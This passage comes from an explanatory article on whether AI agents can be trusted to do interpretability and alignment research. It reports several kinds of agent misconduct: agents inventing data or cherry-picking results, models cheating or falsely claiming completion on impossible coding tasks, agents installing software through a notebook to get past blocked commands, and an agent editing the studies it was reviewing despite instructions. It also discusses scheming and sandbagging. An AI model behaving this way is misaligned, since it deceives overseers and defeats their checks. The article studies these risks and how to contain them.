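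An explainer can do better when it is similar to the model it studies. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes language models trained to explain parts of a model, including what its features respond to. A model trained to explain itself did better than other explainers, even some that were generally more capable. Explainers that were more similar to the target model also described its features better.

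However, an explainer similar to the model it explains may share the fault it is supposed to find. If the same training data gave both models a bias, the explainer may treat the biased behaviour as normal and not report it. Barez and colleagues consider a model's explanations of itself useful for suggesting hypotheses, but insufficient to show that the model has no hidden objective.

Pairing an explainer similar to the target with a judge as different as possible would be sensible, though none of these three studies tests that combination. Basing more of the check on measurements would also help. For example, how strongly the sarcasm feature activates on a sincere compliment doesn't depend on how a language model reads the sentence. Someone still has to think of trying that sentence, which is a good reason to have people write some of the tests.

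### Whether the agent misleads its overseers

Researchers have shown that language models can give misleading explanations to the people or systems overseeing them.

An agent can also mislead people without any hidden aim. Goodfire describes agents that could not download a dataset and invented data showing the trend they expected. Others based their write-up on the one input in 100 that had worked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that training can encourage this because a model loses reward for pointing out problems in its own work.

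Such behaviour still occurs in 2026 models, at least under pressure. In developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks give a model an unusually strong reason to cheat, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary research. But interpretability also includes tasks with no good answer, such as finding a short label for a feature that doesn't represent any single concept.

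Some evidence is more reassuring. The agents that spent six days on open-ended research questions made no significant attempt to exaggerate their results. Bowkis and colleagues also note that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch because the models' intentions tend to be explicit in their written reasoning, but the researchers don't assume this will last.

The larger gap is the lack of a standard test for whether a model is ready to do safety research. Alignment researchers told Transformer they knew of no public benchmark for this and no agreement on what would be good enough. Testing agents on components whose roles are already known shows how well they can explain a component, but not whether they would honestly report a finding that could delay a model's release.

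Researchers call an AI system "scheming" if it secretly pursues its own aims. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith explains why the possibility of scheming calls for stricter checks. A scheming system might sabotage its research or deliberately do worse work than it could. Reviewers who can reliably tell good research from bad could reject the sabotaged work, but they would still not get the research that the system had held back.

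### Keeping the agent within bounds

An interpretability agent has to run experiments, often by writing code with access to another model's weights. It can therefore do damage even if its explanations are excellent.

In a small example at Goodfire, permission settings blocked agents from installing software from the command line. The agents then found that they could install it through the notebook, where those settings didn't apply. They may only have been trying to install a missing package, but the restriction still failed. Goodfire warns that a notebook can let an agent get round limits on reading files, changing them and running commands, unless developers add security checks or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems.

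A more restrictive design gives the agent only a few fixed tools. Haklay and colleagues' circuit-explaining agent could request four operations: read a component's output through the logit lens, patch an activation, look up where a head attends, and list a prompt's tokens. This restriction prevents the agent from installing anything, but also from inventing kinds of experiments that its developers didn't anticipate. Free use of code is most necessary for open-ended work, which is also where the case for using agents is strongest.

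For that work, a team could give the agent a copy of the target model in a sandbox with no internet access. It could also store the original evidence and activity logs where the agent can't change them. This is worthwhile because MechEvalAgent edited some of the studies it was supposed to review, despite instructions not to.

The evidence on containment is mostly such anecdotes. Goodfire does not report how often its agents got round a restriction or how many attempts its settings stopped. A team can count only the attempts it detects, so a low count may mean that the agent stayed within bounds or that the monitoring missed some attempts.

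### Whether people can still check the work

Interpretability experiments are easier to check than experiments in many other fields, because a reviewer with the model and the code can rerun them and see whether the results are the same. But agents can produce a lot of work to review. Haklay and colleagues' agent made 6,382 tool calls while analysing six fairly small circuits three times each. Reading them all at one minute per call would take about 106 hours.

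Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could read every study, approve each one correctly, and still reach the wrong overall conclusion because they treat related evidence as independent. Suppose a team starts with a 20% estimate that a model is scheming, and an agent then produces ten studies that suggest it isn't. Each result is three times as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, leaving a chance of about one in 236,000.

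Suppose that all ten studies rely on the same SAE, and that there is a 10% chance that it fails to capture the relevant features. If it does, the studies provide no evidence about scheming, and the chance of scheming is still 20%. The overall risk is therefore at least 10% × 20%, or 2%. Ten more studies with the same SAE would barely change this risk, but one study using a different method might.

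Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as agents produce more research and start to use arguments that people can't follow. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to check. Researchers could test the condensed version by measuring how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from it. They also propose a direct test of human checking, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them. The share of errors found would be the most important figure for judging this claim.

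People may also lose the skill to check the agents' work. One guide for newcomers maintains that researchers learn their craft by running experiments. If so, a team that gives all the routine experiments to agents may train fewer people who can tell when an experiment is wrong. No study cited here measures this effect. A team could guard against it by having its researchers do some of the work themselves, which would also provide a human baseline.

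### What researchers want to hand over

Few of the researchers quoted here want to remove people from the work today. Rott Shaham and colleagues see MAIA as an aid to human oversight, not a replacement for it, and add that its explanations don't formally verify how a system performs. But Rott Shaham also told MIT CSAIL that the goal was "an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". These statements are compatible if the agent runs the experiments and people decide what to rely on.

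Barez and colleagues propose much the same division in more detail. The agent would extract, rank and explain features and run routine checks. People would set the scope, adjust the priorities, investigate failures and make the decisions. They don't think automated interpretability fully replaces human judgement when the stakes are high.

Advocates of automating alignment research go further, mainly because they think time may be short. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, worries that AI systems will greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans. He wants to build AI systems that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He thinks this is easier than using human labour alone to work out how to align a superintelligence, and that these systems could then help with that harder problem.

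Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes building a trustworthy research system as "much easier" than aligning systems smarter than people. He conceded in January 2026 that alignment researchers still have it easy, because today's models aren't really superhuman.

Carlsmith's plan lets people keep control. He uses "hand-off" only for when people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Without a hand-off, agents could still do all the research while people evaluated it and stepped in when they saw a problem.

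How well a handover would work depends on how much of the research people can evaluate. Carlsmith describes three kinds of work. The easiest to evaluate is work where success means improving a number. Ordinary science is harder, but people can check its claims with experiments and mathematics. Conceptual research is the hardest, because people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right. He is optimistic about automating the empirical part of alignment research, and hopes the results will improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

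Bowkis and colleagues are more sceptical because they think the empirical work also requires difficult judgements. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or readings of the model's activations, and then judge how much these reveal about what the model would do. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, because progress in capabilities eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, while only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment.

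Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for interpretability claims that an intervention can refute, such as the claim that an attention head copies names. The sceptics' doubts apply mainly to claims that depend on a chain of judgements no single experiment can test, such as the claim that a model is honest because its "deception" feature stayed inactive.

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in today's limited assistants is "very little evidence" about more capable systems working independently. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, was less pessimistic in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that confidence in an early system might make people more confident in the next generation, but added that it might not.

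When each generation of agents judges the next, small chances of error add up. If each generation has a 95% chance of judging its successor correctly, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that ten judgements in a row are correct is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). People can improve those odds by checking each step afresh, which is a reason to keep them involved even after several successes.

### One label, two uses

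How much review a label needs depends on how people use it. Suppose an agent labels a feature "the model is deceiving the user".

A researcher might use this label to choose an experiment. She reads a few exemplars to check that the label isn't obviously wrong, then steers the feature to see whether the model lies more often. If nothing changes, she has spent perhaps an hour and learned something about the feature. She doesn't need a second reviewer at this stage because the experiment tests the label.

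A developer might use the same label as evidence that a model is safe to deploy. If the feature stayed inactive throughout 10,000 test conversations, the developer might conclude that the model did not deceive anyone in them. A mistake could lead the developer to deploy a deceptive model, and later experiments might not catch the mistake before deployment.

| | Choosing an experiment | Supporting a decision to deploy |
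|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong label | About an hour | Possibly the release of a dangerous model |
| Most harmful kind of mistake | A label with no connection to the feature | A feature that is inactive during some deception |
| Who can check it | The researcher running the experiment | People who did not produce the label, with help from a dissimilar model |
| Evidence needed | A few exemplars | Known lies, near misses, interventions and a different method |
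| When to check again | If the experiment gives a puzzling result | Whenever the developer changes the model or the SAE |

For the second use, the reviewer first has to estimate how often the feature misses a lie, using conversations in which the model is known to have lied. If the feature activates in all of 300 such conversations, the reviewer can be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of lies like those in the sample. But the model may represent white lies, false excuses and planned deception differently, so the reviewer needs a separate sample for each kind of lie that matters.

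Even a feature that never missed a known lie would not settle the question, because the test conversations might not include the situations in which the model would deceive people, or the model might recognise the test and behave differently. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that would not fail for the same reasons, such as an audit of the model's behaviour or a search of its training data. Nanda similarly calls for a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence.

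The easiest mistake is to start using a label as safety evidence without checking it. For example, an agent writes a label, a researcher finds it useful for browsing, and a year later someone copies it from the database into a safety report. Barez and colleagues want regulators to distinguish automated hypotheses from findings that have passed human or causal checks. A team can apply the same rule to its own database by storing each label with its author, the version of the model it describes and a list of the checks it has passed. Researchers can still use a label that has passed no checks to come up with experiments, but it shouldn't appear in the case for deploying a model.
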